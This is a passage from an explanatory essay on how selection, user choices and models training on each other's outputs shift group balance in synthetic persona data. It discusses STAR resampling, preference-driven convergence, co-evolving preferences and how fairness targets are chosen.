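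STAR reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets when only the classifiers formed a chain. It failed on FairFace because the generator produced too few non-white faces to fill the quotas. When the generators formed a chain too, applying STAR to them preserved the balance of groups better than applying it to the classifiers. But it reduced accuracy on two datasets, made the classifiers less fair on a third, and couldn't restore the smallest groups on FairFace. Reusing a small group's examples more often may expose that group to more of the errors that build up over the rounds.

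STAR can only balance groups that it can identify. The classifier for digit colour was perfect, and the one for gender on CelebA was right 98% of the time. But the race classifier on FairFace averaged only 62% accuracy, with a gap of 43 percentage points between the groups it recognised best and worst. Quotas based on such labels could fill a minority group's places with misclassified members of the majority.

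Persona records that state gender and ethnicity avoid this problem, but in ordinary biographies and stories, developers would have to infer both from names or pronouns. The study used only images, so it is also unclear how well STAR would work on text. Like weighting, STAR would leave the wording unchanged.

### How users' choices train a model

Users also select outputs when they pick one of several answers, share a picture or edit a draft. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model repeatedly trained on the outputs people choose can converge to the outputs they like most, according to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026). This is called implicit preference optimisation because it happens through ordinary training on the chosen outputs, without a separate reward model or DPO.

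The mathematics is simple in the toy case. Suppose users see two generated engineers at a time, and when one is a man and the other a woman, they choose the man 60% of the time. If *p* is the current share of women, their share among the chosen engineers is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.4

The first term covers pairs of two women, and the second covers mixed pairs. If women start at 20% of personas, their share falls to 16.8% after one round and 2.7% after ten. If users instead chose the woman in 60% of mixed pairs, her group's share would rise to 64% after ten rounds. If users had no preference, it would stay at 20%.

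More choice speeds this up. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, the probability of each output *x* becomes

p′(x) = p(x) × exp(τ r(x)) / Σ p(z) exp(τ r(z))

where *r* is how much users like an output, τ is how consistently they choose what they like, and the sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. With the same preference for men, women's share would fall to 0.4% after ten rounds.

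Users who choose men only 60% of the time eventually see only men, a result much more extreme than the preference that caused it. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to who should appear in a population, even if it is a reasonable guide to which answer is most helpful.

### When preferences follow the model

This calculation assumes that users' preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, dropped that assumption, citing research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions. In their model, preferences move a little towards the average of what the model generates:

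new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

Here β is how quickly users adapt. Wei and colleagues prove that if a model trains only on outputs that users chose, any single type of output can take over, provided it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences. If users first saw mostly female chief executives, they might come to expect them and choose them more often, and the next model would then train on even more of them.

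To test this, the team repeatedly trained an image generator on pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, using a formula to simulate users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

These results are weak evidence about changing preferences. The simulated users started with a preference for only one kind of picture, and β was just 0.01, so a fixed preference would probably have produced much the same outcome. A more informative test would start with users who have only a slight preference and measure whether the model's output strengthens it.

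When real pictures made up 90% of each round's data, the mix stayed close to even whichever preference the users started with. The paper also proves that enough real data always leads to a single stable outcome, but the proof relies on worst-case estimates. At the experiment's settings, it guarantees this only if generated pictures make up less than one ten-billionth of the data, so the stability observed with 10% generated pictures is more useful to a developer.

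### When human choices backfire

Training a single model on more of the outputs that users choose should bring it closer to their preferences. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. Persona pipelines already pass data from one model to another in one direction, as when Ai2 used NVIDIA's personas for Olmo 3.

Their main example links a model that writes captions to one that generates images. Extra human selection directly raises a quality that users want in the captions by one unit, but lowers a second quality by one unit. Both changes affect the image model, whose output then affects the caption model. Through this loop, the drop in the second quality lowers the first by 1.5 units, so users end up half a unit worse off.

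With the paper's numbers, however, the two models would never settle at this result, because one part of the change grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each pass through the loop. The example therefore shows that the formula can give a negative answer, but not that training would lead to one.

A simulation in the same paper is more convincing. Selecting more outputs for the first model improved both models when they influenced each other weakly. When they influenced each other strongly, it still improved the first model but made the second worse for its own users. One company could therefore make its personas more popular with its customers while degrading a model that another company trains on them. How often this happens in practice is unknown, since it depends on how strongly real models influence each other.

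### Who sets the target

Anyone who uses selection to correct a bias has to choose a target. Wang and colleagues treated an even split between left and right as neutral. Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas for STAR but stressed that no mix of groups is neutral or objectively best. When users' choices drive the training, the target is whatever the remaining users prefer, and people who have already left don't influence it.

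In Wei and colleagues' method, the platform sets a minimum share for each type of output, then looks for the cheapest real data that will maintain it. In their test, four kinds of picture each had to make up at least 8% of the output. With real data designed for this purpose, the team met the target using 33% real pictures. An even mix of real pictures missed the target at 50% and met it at 80%, where it cost about one and a half times as much as the designed data. The method can efficiently protect a group the platform has chosen, but it doesn't help decide which groups should have a minimum or how high to set it.

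STAR draws on a more ambitious idea called algorithmic reparation, which Davis, Williams and Yang proposed in 2021. Supporters of reparation want models to help redress past discrimination, if necessary by favouring marginalised groups instead of treating everyone equally. Equal quotas only roughly approximate this, as Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge, because a reparative target would depend on the history of the groups and the task.

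One argument for a reparative target is that data can carry the effects of past discrimination. In the 1930s, a US government agency drew maps that rated Black and Jewish neighbourhoods as hazardous for lending. Banks and government probably used them to decide who got loans, which contributed to segregation and to lower rates of home ownership among Black families. A model that matched later housing data would reproduce the results of that policy as if they were natural. Leaving a loop alone isn't neutral either, since selection and training may already be pushing it in some direction. A correction made in every round can also build up, just as a bias can.

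One objection to a reparative target is that it makes personas less representative of real people, which rules it out for simulated surveys. Another is that the people who choose the target may have no mandate from the groups concerned, whose members could disagree about what redress would look like. Corrections can also overshoot, as may have happened when Gemini generated mostly female engineers.

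Measures of fairness can also conflict. On one set of digits, STAR brought the two groups' rates of favourable labels closer, but after round 15 the gap in their error rates began to widen. This happened partly because errors were measured against the original labels, which STAR is designed to move away from. An evaluator who trusts those labels would call this a loss of fairness, while a supporter of reparation would expect it.

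Matching the real population matters much less for fictional characters, example biographies or general training data. For these uses, a developer can reasonably choose a corrective target, but should publish it with the dataset so that nobody mistakes the personas for a sample of real people.
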